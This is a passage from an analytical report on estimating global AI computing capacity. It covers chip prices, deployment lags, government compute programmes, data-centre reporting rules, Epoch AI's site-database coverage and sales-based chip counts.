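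Newer chips are still much better value. In Bernstein's October figures, a Rubin rack costs 82% more than a GB200 rack but has 3.5 times the performance, so performance per dollar nearly doubles. Higher memory prices matter most when a company reorders a design it already has, because it pays more for the same performance. Since performance per dollar changes between chip generations, applying one conversion rate to several years of capex gives a poor estimate of computing power. A rate based on newer chips overstates the performance of the H100s bought in 2023.

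### The $40 billion order for Abilene

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for Abilene, or $100,000 per chip. Epoch AI points out that GB200 racks, including networking, typically cost less than $50,000 per GPU, which would make the order worth about $20 billion. Bernstein's estimates are similar. Its 2025 figure of $3.4 million for the computing hardware in a 72-GPU rack comes to about $47,000 per GPU, and its October 2026 figure comes to about $57,000. Oracle's capex for the whole company was about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, which was also too little to support a $40 billion order.

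Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may include buildings and other non-computing costs, which would explain most but not all of the gap. At 2,080 watts each, 400,000 GPUs need about 0.83 GW of IT power, and a complete site of that size would cost about $32 billion according to Epoch AI's model. Bernstein's 2025 estimate of $5.9 million per rack, including all the physical infrastructure, gives $33 billion.

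In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who quote numbers of GB200s usually mean single GPUs, although a GB200 is strictly a module containing two. If the report meant modules, the 400,000 would contain 800,000 GPUs and could well cost $40 billion. But those GPUs would need about 1.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI expects Abilene to cost $32 billion, which would pay for only half that much power. Epoch AI also raises the possibility that the $40 billion covers an expansion beyond the first 400,000 chips. The reported chip count is more believable than the reported cost, but it was still a plan. In March 2026 Abilene had 510,000 H100e, which corresponds to only about 200,000 GPUs.

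### From sold to operating

The deployment lag includes the server maker's assembly, any wait in storage until a building has power and cooling, and installation. Chips that Nvidia has not yet delivered do not count as sold. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion, about 30% of a quarter's sales.

CoreWeave has given the clearest public evidence on the later stages. The three-month lag it reported in May 2025 fits its product launches, since it began offering GB200 systems in February 2025, a quarter after Nvidia's first substantial sales of them. It later said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwell chips "within weeks of receiving access to the requisite data center infrastructure", so Epoch AI shortens CoreWeave's lag to about five weeks for the last quarter of 2025. However, the three-month lag is measured from when the chips arrive and the later period from when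 the building is ready, so the later period leaves out any time the chips spent waiting for the building. Neither period includes the server maker's work.

Another reason Epoch AI assumes a short lag at CoreWeave is that the company added 260 megawatts in that quarter, and buying the chips a full quarter early would have left billions of dollars of equipment idle. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, of which 781,000, or 92%, were running.

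The share of computing capacity in operation was probably lower for the world as a whole. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI counts 16 million as running if chips start operating one quarter after sale, and 12 million if they take two quarters, because those were the totals sold by September and by June. Each extra month of lag removes about 1.3 million H100e from the count, more than the whole of Colossus 2. The lag has such a large effect because sales are growing so fast.

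The higher figure is right only if most owners are nearly as quick as CoreWeave, and some evidence suggests that the largest ones are not. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" for lack of power. Notebookcheck's *The GPU war is over* and Benzinga both reported this as an admission that Microsoft had such chips, but his wording was more tentative and he gave no number. In October 2026, TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* reported an allegation that Amazon was taking in billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, although some of its sites had no electricity for them.

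The only figure for a hyperscaler comes from the Guardian, which cited internal documents in reporting in August 2026 that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed. *Баланс не сходится* (Авдеев, 2026), published on the Russian site ServerNews, notes that Microsoft had reportedly planned to reach 1.8 million by the end of 2024, and that experts had forecast about twice the installed number. Microsoft called the Guardian's estimates inaccurate, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). Even if the count is right, the shortfall does not prove that the missing chips are in storage, because the forecasts may have been too high or Microsoft may have bought fewer but more powerful chips.

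Bernstein forecasts a similar gap. It expects the AI equipment shipped worldwide in 2026 to need 35.5 GW of data-centre capacity, and the United States to add about 18 GW. It attributes the difference partly to the deployment lag and partly to construction in other countries, but does not say how much each contributes.

Bernstein's estimate of 27 GW for shipments in 2025 is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, which implies sales of about 13 million H100e. At Abilene's ratio and Bernstein's PUE, those chips would need about 18 GW. Even if all of them were as inefficient as the H100, they would need less than 23 GW. Bernstein may be counting chips that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta's own designs, or the two may disagree about how many chips companies bought.

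## What do government programmes and official statistics show?

Governments have also announced large AI computing programmes, and they publish budgets and tender documents of a kind that companies usually keep private. This makes a government's promises fairly easy to find, but the number of chips it has running is harder to find out.

| Programme | Headline sum | Public money | Computing promised | Latest count of what exists |
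|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | €30 billion | Up to €10 billion | At least 600,000 H100e | None |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹104 billion | All of the ₹104 billion | More than 38,000 GPUs | About 17,300 GPUs (June 2025) |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | £1 billion | All of it | 20 times its early-2025 capacity by 2030 | About 6,500 chips (July 2025) |
| Abu Dhabi AI campus | No official total | No official total | 5 GW | No official count |

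### Europe's gigafactories

In July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres that it hopes will make Europe less dependent on American technology. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion of the €30 billion total, and private investors the rest (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). The total is equivalent to $34 billion (DW, 2026), less than half of what Amazon spent in July–September 2026.

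Only a small part of the public money is firm. The buyer is EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries acquire supercomputers. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out an initial EU contribution of €1 billion, with €100 million for each of four medium-sized projects and €200 million for each of three larger ones. Another €4 billion depends on the next long-term EU budget. Participating countries must at least match each sum, which brings the public total to at least €10 billion.

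None of this money pays directly for construction. The winning consortia must finance the sites and their running costs themselves, and public bodies will then buy computing time from them over, for example, five years. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. The €30 billion therefore includes both construction finance and later payments for a service, and some of it will also appear in companies' capex.

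The four medium-sized projects must each start with at least 25,000 H100e and grow to 75,000. The three larger ones must each start with 40,000 and grow to 100,000. Together, the seven projects would have 220,000 H100e in the first phase and 600,000 in the second. The second-phase total is just over half of what Epoch AI now counts at Colossus 2.

These minimums are low for €30 billion, which would buy nearly 800,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio of computing power to cost, or about 1.9 million with Rubin chips at Bernstein's October prices. The consortia may build more than the minimum, but the EU will not pay them extra for it.

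Stan's figure of at least 100,000 chips per gigafactory applies only to the three larger sites, and it is in H100 equivalents (H100e), not physical chips. A medium-sized gigafactory could reach 75,000 H100e with about 30,000 GB200-generation GPUs.

No gigafactory is running yet. The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids. The lack of bids by then is weak evidence about demand, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days.

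In an update to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU extended the bidding deadline for medium-sized projects to 4 February 2027 so that member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their money. *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity* lists 18 member states that have signed the joint purchasing agreement, but evidently not all the countries involved had their funds in place. The selected sites have up to 18 months after signing contracts to begin operating, so some may not open until the second half of 2028 or later.

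Europe now has a network of 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) describes a plan for up to 25,000 H100e at each, or up to 475,000 in total. But EuroHPC JU puts the most powerful existing one, JUPITER in Germany, at about 24,000, so the network's current total must be well below 475,000.

Even official lists of existing machines may include some that have not yet arrived. When EuroHPC JU launched the gigafactories call in July 2026, it listed the French supercomputer Alice Recoque among the systems it had "already deployed". In November, its *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) gave the machine's arrival date as 2027.

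### India's "onboarded" GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹104 billion, a little over $1 billion, for AI development in general. The government subsidises access to GPUs that private companies supply, instead of building its own data centres. PIB, the government's press office, gives a price of ₹65 an hour, which Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026) puts at nearly a third of the global average.

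A minister told parliament in March 2026 that the IndiaAI Mission had "onboarded" 38,231 GPUs, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Not all of them were necessarily running. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported that suppliers had installed about 17,300 GPUs by June 2025, when the government had approved 34,333. The installed share has probably risen since then, but officials have continued to quote the larger total rather than the number installed.

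Later totals conflict. In February 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised another 20,000 GPUs within a week. *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* reports a rise to 62,000 and a target of 200,000. The government's Digital India site still gave the total as more than 38,000 in October 2026. The site may be out of date, or the new GPUs may still be on order. Either way, the 38,000 figure can't be read as H100e, because the suppliers offer a mixture of chips from several makers.

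By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, as ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That would keep 38,231 GPUs running for only about ten days. The total may leave out separate allocations for the 20 Indian AI models that the mission supports, so actual use could be considerably higher. Suppliers also don't have to rely on the programme for customers. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) describes 14 companies that may sell their capacity abroad.

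### Britain and the Gulf

Britain's AI Research Resource is easier to measure because the state pays for the machines and publishes their specifications. Its largest computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, entered full service in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to one H100. Dawn, in Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. The government has promised £1 billion to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, which would bring it to perhaps 100,000–130,000 H100 equivalents, about a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

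The Gulf plans are far larger but much less transparent. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, a state-backed Emirati company, is building it, and OpenAI plans to use 1 GW under the name Stargate UAE. The partners expected the first 200 MW in 2026.

Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. G42's first large approval, in November 2025, was much smaller. The US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or about 88,000 H100e, to G42 and the same number to Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. These export licences permit sales but do not show whether the chips have arrived.

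One of the few counts of chips actually in the UAE comes from Microsoft. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there. The A100 is just under a third as fast as its successor, the H100, so this equals about 6,800 H100e.

### Who owns "sovereign AI"?

Nvidia groups sales for national AI projects under the name "sovereign AI". The term refers to a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. These sales made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

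Chip sales worldwide came to about 13 million H100e in 2025, and Nvidia makes most of the world's AI computing capacity, so 15% of its sales would be roughly one to two million H100e. The public machines in Europe, India and Britain account for only a small fraction of this, so most of the chips in the category must be somewhere else, and probably belong to companies.

Governments can sponsor a site without owning any of it. They may offer land, power and permits, promise to buy computing time, or invest through a state fund. Five companies, Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda, are bidding together for one European gigafactory, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). Their plan would link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden.

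The users may not be European either. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender allows hyperscalers to be major customers, and that the services they run may be exempt from some of the sovereignty conditions. A gigafactory owned by a European cloud company could therefore serve an American one and still count as European sovereign capacity.

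Sovereign AI capacity therefore overlaps with that of cloud companies, and outsiders have few ways to check how much. The five hyperscalers accounted for slightly over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the other buyers.

### The Stargate announcement

Stargate, the best-known project announced at a government venue, was a joint venture and not a government programme. President Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle at the White House on 21 January 2025 as they presented the venture, which intended to invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years. The initial investors were those three companies and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. They said they would begin with $100 billion immediately. Trump offered help with energy and permits, but Congress had not approved any money for the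 project, and the $500 billion was never part of the federal budget.

The companies did not yet have all the money and expected to raise much of it later from lenders and other investors. By September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had announced sites with nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of planned investment. That works out at about $57 billion per gigawatt, close to Nvidia's estimate of the cost and well above Epoch AI's or Bernstein's.

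Most of this construction has been done under separate agreements between OpenAI and its partners rather than through one jointly owned company. The joint venture has no obvious role at Abilene, where Oracle owns the computers. OpenAI still uses the name Stargate for its wider data-centre programme, including projects abroad. A site can therefore carry the name without using any of the joint venture's money, which makes progress towards the original $500 billion hard to measure.

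### What governments record

Neither the United States nor the EU publishes a count of the AI chips on its territory, though China publishes national totals for computing capacity. The closest the United States came was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power.

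The order initially set the threshold at a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second at a single data centre, equal to about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. At the power use CoreWeave disclosed for 2024, such a cluster would need about 74 megawatts of IT power. The order did not specify a number format, and in 16-bit arithmetic reaching the threshold would take twice as many chips. Smaller clusters were exempt, however many a company owned.

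These reports would have given officials, but not the public, a close estimate of the largest American sites' computing power in H100e. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reporting in September 2024 but never finalised it. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before the Stargate announcement.

American energy statistics cover more sites in less detail. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, gets its regular electricity figures from utilities and normally counts data centres as commercial customers. In 2026 it began pilot surveys of data centres in a few regions. Survey answers about electricity use can show how much power a site draws, but not which chips use it.

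In the main federal estimate, published in December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's total. This is an average of about 20 GW across all data centres, not only those for AI. The laboratory calculated much of the total from commercial data on server shipments and assumptions about how much power servers use, so it is only a partly independent check on estimates based on chip sales.

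The EU has a much lower reporting threshold. Operators must report every year on data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for about 340 H100s at CoreWeave's rate. Sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt. The reports cover IT power, energy, water, waste heat and several other items, but the EU publishes only totals for each country and for the bloc.

The rules also require a figure for server capacity, but it relies on a benchmark designed for ordinary processors, so it is a poor guide to the number of AI chips. The IT power figures are more useful, although a site full of GPUs can have the same figure as one full of ordinary web servers. If the EU published these figures separately for AI sites, analysts could convert them into a rough range of H100e.

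## Why does so much capacity go unreported?

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues gathered public information on about 500 computing clusters that started up between 2019 and early 2025. They estimated that these clusters made up only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity.

The study counted a cluster if its AI chips were on one campus and together had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The researchers ran automated web searches covering six years in 12-day steps, then used a language model to pick out about 2,500 possible clusters from more than 20,000 websites. They added others from company announcements and existing lists, and looked for details of each cluster's chips, owner, location and starting date.

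"Trends in AI Supercomputers" found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. Hardware costs and power needs doubled roughly every year. The largest cluster in March 2025 was xAI's original Colossus, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power need of about 300 MW. Companies' share of the total performance in the paper's dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The United States had about 75% of that total and China 15%.

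The growth rates come from the 57 clusters that were each among the ten most powerful when they opened. These rates could be wrong if companies kept some of the largest clusters secret, and the study's coverage of several big companies was very poor. The table compares the number of chips the study located with public estimates of how many each company had, mostly at the end of 2024.

| Company and chips | Public estimate | Located | Share located |
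|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, H100s | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
| Microsoft, H100s | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google, H100s | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Google, TPUs | More than 4 million | 95,000 | Less than 4% |
| ByteDance, H100s and similar | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Amazon, H100s | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Apple, H100s | 180,000 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are rough because nobody has verified the public estimates. Amazon's figure is zero even though the company announced clusters of 20,000 H100s in 2023. The researchers left those clusters out because Amazon did not say whether the chips were on one campus.

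Pilz and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by what companies gain from publicity. Nvidia and AMD sell to many buyers, so news of a successful project helps them find more customers. Google mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres and had little reason to publicise them. A hyperscaler may announce its largest cluster to impress investors, but it gains nothing by listing the smaller ones.

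### How much of the world's capacity can be located?

Epoch AI's site database relies more on satellite images and permits than on company announcements. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts this at about 15% of the 15 million H100e delivered worldwide by then. The hundreds of clusters in the earlier study covered about the same share of the world's capacity.

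According to Epoch AI, coverage reached 44%, across 86 sites, in September 2026 and 46% on 3 December. The late-November version of the database had 99 sites with a total of 15.7 GW of IT power. The 13 sites added since September raised coverage by only two percentage points, probably because the world's stock was also growing. Chip sales in the last quarter of 2025 alone added about 4 million H100e. If the stock grows at a similar pace, the database has to grow quickly to keep its coverage steady.

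Epoch AI calculates coverage as follows:

coverage = H100e located at known sites ÷ H100e in operation worldwide

The world total comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, adjusted for the delay between chips being delivered and being put to use. The launch figure used all delivered chips, including those not yet running. Adjusting for the delay would have raised that figure by a few percentage points, so the improvement since then is slightly smaller than it looks.

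The 90% interval for the latest figure, 30% to 79%, is wide because both numbers in the division are uncertain. In most of the intervals in Epoch AI's sales data, the top is about twice the bottom. Coverage also depends on the assumed lag. Assuming two quarters instead of one would have raised coverage at the end of 2025 by a third, even with the same number of chips found.

The located capacity is also an estimate. Epoch AI expects its figure for a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It usually has to infer a site's chips from what the owner was buying, which matters because a megawatt of Blackwell GPUs has nearly 1.8 times the computing power of a megawatt of H100s. Errors at individual sites partly cancel out across the 99 sites, but an error in an assumption applied to every site does not.

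Taken at face value, the interval means that the world has between 1.3 and 3.3 times as much capacity as Epoch AI has located.

Figures for known sites can change quickly too. The late-November version of the database lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, up from 946, and 1.475 million H100e, up from 1.11 million. This puts the site ahead of New Carlisle in power as well as computing.

### Gaps in company accounts

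Unreported capacity is hard to estimate from capital expenditure because the hyperscalers do not publish how much of it goes to AI. Oracle's capital expenditure has risen about fivefold since before ChatGPT's release, but Epoch AI notes that the company does not attribute all of its cloud growth to AI. Its accounts therefore do not show how many AI chips it has.

Sellers' accounts can also fail to separate AI hardware from other products. AMD reports a single figure for data-centre revenue, which includes both AI chips and ordinary server processors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that AI chips brought in 35–50% of that revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly $1.5–2.3 billion.

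Leases are harder to trace than purchases. Before a lease begins, the tenant's accounts show it only as a future payment, usually combined with many others. Bloomberg's count of $1.3 trillion in such leases doesn't identify the sites. According to SemiAnalysis research cited by Epoch AI, Oracle took on more than 2 GW of American data-centre leases between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company. Little of this was apparent from its 2024 capex of about $11 billion. But leases that have not begun mostly hide future capacity, because a building that isn't ready has no chips running in it.

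Some sites belong to a joint venture rather than to the company that uses them. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is the best-known example. In October 2025, Meta formed a venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The funds own 80% of the venture, which pays for the buildings and their power and cooling systems and rents them to Meta. Much of the construction cost therefore stays out of Meta's capex, although any servers Meta buys for the site will still count.

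Epoch AI expects the finished site to have about 5 million H100e, equal to a quarter of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025. Outside investors also own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI attributes all of it to SpaceXAI for simplicity.

Rented computing power appears in the owner's capex, not the user's. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers, while Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave. Outsiders can't tell from Microsoft's or Meta's capex how many chips these contracts cover, so they have to rely on what the neoclouds publish.

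Private neoclouds may publish very little. CoreWeave was one of them until March 2025, when it had to file detailed information with the American securities regulator in preparation for selling shares to the public. The filing listed a total of 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. Pilz and colleagues had traced only about 57,000 of the company's GPUs. Epoch AI believes there are at least dozens of other neoclouds, and American companies that stay private have no duty to publish similar figures.

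Chips that a company designs for its own use are even harder to count. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it has, and there was no public price for them while Google was the only buyer, so You and colleagues have to estimate the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google. Amazon does not disclose its total number of Trainium chips either, though it has given figures for some of its sites.

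### Hidden sites and hidden tenants

Developers often keep a data centre's future user secret while they negotiate for land, power and tax breaks. They may ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, or apply through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Officials in Pima County, Arizona, signed such agreements over a site called Project Blue. In 2025, residents learned from a county memo obtained by journalists that Amazon was the intended user. In Louisiana, the electricity filings for Hyperion named the customer as Laidley LLC, a Meta subsidiary, so a search for "Meta" might have missed them.

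Even very large companies' sites can go unnoticed for a while. Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. It learned of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times. If researchers find some sites by accident, they have probably missed others.

Small sites are even easier to miss, and there are many of them. Epoch AI thinks data centres below 100 megawatts could make up a significant share of the world's capacity. CoreWeave's 2025 filing listed 32 data centres, averaging about 11 megawatts each. xAI reportedly built a site in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs, which would need only about 18 megawatts if they were H100s.

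The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 4.4 GW of IT power, more than a quarter of the database's total. The other 94 average 120 MW. A hundred unlisted sites of 45 MW each would have as much power as the largest five, but each would be unlikely to make national news.

Finding a data centre does not always reveal who uses it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* warns against assuming that either developer rents all of its providers' capacity. The contract for a particular building, including the share the tenant gets, is often secret.

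AI developers rarely disclose which cluster they used to train a model when they release it. Pilz and colleagues looked for the clusters behind the 25 largest known training runs and found a plausible match for about half, and official confirmation for only a third. They found none for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* provides similar evidence from a wider group, the 4,000 models most downloaded from the company's platform by May 2026. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose published training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Many news outlets have reported that DeepSeek also trains on them, but its model documentation does not mention this. Hugging Face searched only published documents, so its results measure disclosure, not how many developers use each chip.

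### Unlocated chips and uncounted chips

Most of the capacity missing from Epoch AI's database is recorded elsewhere. The sellers' revenue includes sales of these chips, and analysts have already counted the chips in the world total but cannot match them to specific buildings.

Researchers often know who owns the capacity they cannot locate. The five hyperscalers hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a good part of the unlocated capacity must be in their data centres. For other chips, the owner is unknown too. Roughly a quarter of all Nvidia computing power belongs to companies and institutions that Epoch AI does not list individually, and Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown. Many are probably neoclouds, but the group also includes research laboratories and businesses that run their own AI systems. Nvidia's revenue also includes chips smuggled into China, but the recorded buyers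 of those chips are not the ones using them.

A smaller amount of capacity is missing from the sales estimates too. Epoch AI tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but not those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it believes are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. The estimates also leave out older chips, because coverage starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three.

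These gaps make the coverage figure too high, because the world total that Epoch AI divides by leaves out the uncounted chips. The effect is probably small, since sales have grown so fast that the old chips add little, and the five companies make the large majority of AI chips.

Amazon's chips are a more difficult case. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's sites at New Carlisle and in Mississippi had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026. An estimate by You and colleagues put the total number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million, because they judged that these sites had about half of them. They used analysts' estimates of production to check that the total was plausible. Still, if Amazon had another very large Trainium site that nobody had noticed, its chips could be missing from both the list of sites and the estimate of sales.

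### Announced capacity that does not exist

Counts based on announcements can also be too high, because they may include unbuilt sites and list others more than once. Pilz and colleagues used only 470 of the 825 entries in their dataset for their main analysis. They removed 113 because the clusters were only planned and 92 because they might be duplicates. Most of the other entries they removed were too small to qualify.

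Including the planned clusters would have more than doubled the count, since they accounted for 920,000 H100s, compared with 830,000 in the clusters confirmed as operating. The researchers marked an entry as a duplicate if they saw more than a 25% chance that it repeated another, so they probably removed some real clusters too, which lowers coverage.

Duplicates are common partly because several companies may announce the same project. A list that entered Abilene once for each of its three companies would count a $32 billion site as $96 billion. Sites also change names. The Microsoft site near Atlanta was "Microsoft Fayetteville" in Epoch AI's launch announcement and is now "Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta". Project Rainier, the computing that Amazon built for Anthropic, covers both New Carlisle and the Mississippi site, so a list could easily count the project and then each site again.

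Announced data centres often open late. Sightline, a research firm, found that more than a quarter of the 110 data-centre projects due to open in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). In July 2026, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* gave a higher figure, but it was the upper end of a forecast and measured capacity rather than the number of projects.

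In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 have done so, and Abilene probably has. In late November 2026, Meta's Prometheus had 676 MW of IT power and Microsoft's Atlanta site had 636 MW, or about 0.8 GW of facility power each at the peak PUE that Epoch AI assumes for hyperscalers. Either construction has slipped or Epoch AI has revised its view of the sites. All five were under construction when Epoch AI made the forecasts, so sites where construction has not begun are likely to fall further short of forecasts.

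Several organisations count American projects that have met local opposition, and their totals have risen quickly.

| Counted by | Period | Projects | Size | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | 25 | At least 4.7 GW | Cancelled |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | Blocked or stalled |
| Data Center Watch | Jan–March 2026 | At least 75 | More than $130 billion | Delayed or cancelled |
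| Relae | July–Sept 2025 | 7 | – | Stopped |
| Relae | July–Sept 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The Heatmap Pro figures come from Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, which gives only six cancellations for 2024. Fortune (2026) reported Data Center Watch's 2025 total in May, and a second Fortune article (2026) reported its newer total in June. Relae's figures are in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

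The totals differ mainly because some include delays. Fortune counted just over 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, which suggests that most of the 75 or more projects in Data Center Watch's count were only delayed. A project can also go ahead after residents vote against it, as a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, did when construction began weeks after the vote.

Calculating a cancellation rate from these totals would require the number of projects proposed over the same period. Developers sometimes propose more sites than they intend to build, so even a high rate would not show that the build-out was failing. The 4.7 GW of cancelled capacity that Heatmap Pro counted in 2025 is about a quarter of the 18 GW that Bernstein expects the United States to add in 2026, but the cancelled sites would have opened over several years. The count also includes data centres that are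 not for AI.

Cancellations have much less effect on estimates based on chip sales. Of the 16 projects in Relae's latest count, local governments formally rejected seven and blocked four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Projects that fail at the planning stage contain no chips, and a company that has already ordered chips for such a site can install them elsewhere.

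## How are chips counted from sales records?

A company that sells AI chips has to tell its shareholders how much it earned from them, or at least from a larger group of products that includes them. Dividing the chip revenue by the price of a chip gives an estimate of how many were sold. Epoch AI builds most of its world total this way. It is most confident in its count for Nvidia, which publishes the most detail, and least confident in its count for Amazon, which uses its chips itself or rents them out and so has no chip sales to report.

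### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into compute and networking. Compute covers GPUs and other server hardware, along with a little software and cloud income. It came to $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the following year and $111.0 billion in the nine months after that. Epoch AI turns these sums into computing power in five steps:

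1. Take Nvidia's compute revenue for a quarter.
2. Remove software and cloud income, about 1–5% of the total.
3. Divide the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers say when they present the results.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price, which gives the number of chips.
5. Multiply the number of chips by the model's computing power in H100e.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips. At $37,000 each, near the middle of Epoch AI's price range, that revenue represents about 300,000 GPUs. Each counts as roughly 2.5 H100e, so together they equal about 750,000 H100e. Nvidia's quarters end about a month after calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assigns about two-thirds of these chips, or 201,000, to the last quarter of 2024 and the rest to early 2025.

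The third step depends on how much Nvidia discloses. For February to April 2025, Nvidia said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of compute revenue and reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales. In other quarters, Epoch AI has to infer the split from launch dates and vaguer remarks. It also counts the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, as an H100, because Nvidia never published separate sales figures, and it ignores minor models such as the L40.

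### What does a chip cost?

Buyers rarely say what they paid, so the prices come from journalists, analysts and occasional remarks by executives. The table shows the price ranges Epoch AI uses for the main chips.

| Chip | Period | Price per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
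| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 |
| GB200 | All | $33,000–42,000 |
| GB300 | All | $38,000–49,000 |

Reported H100 prices vary a lot. In March 2024 CNBC cited analysts' estimates of $25,000–40,000, while in September the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia had cut its price to $20,000–23,000. Prices differ partly because some are for a bare GPU and others are for a GPU's share of a complete server. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that the eight H100s in a server cost about $24,000 each, but the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU.

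Nvidia's average price per chip lies between those two prices, because it sells some complete servers but leaves most of the assembly to companies such as Dell. One estimate from 2023 put Nvidia's own servers at 20% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI allows for this by setting its H100 price ranges somewhat above the reported price of a bare chip.

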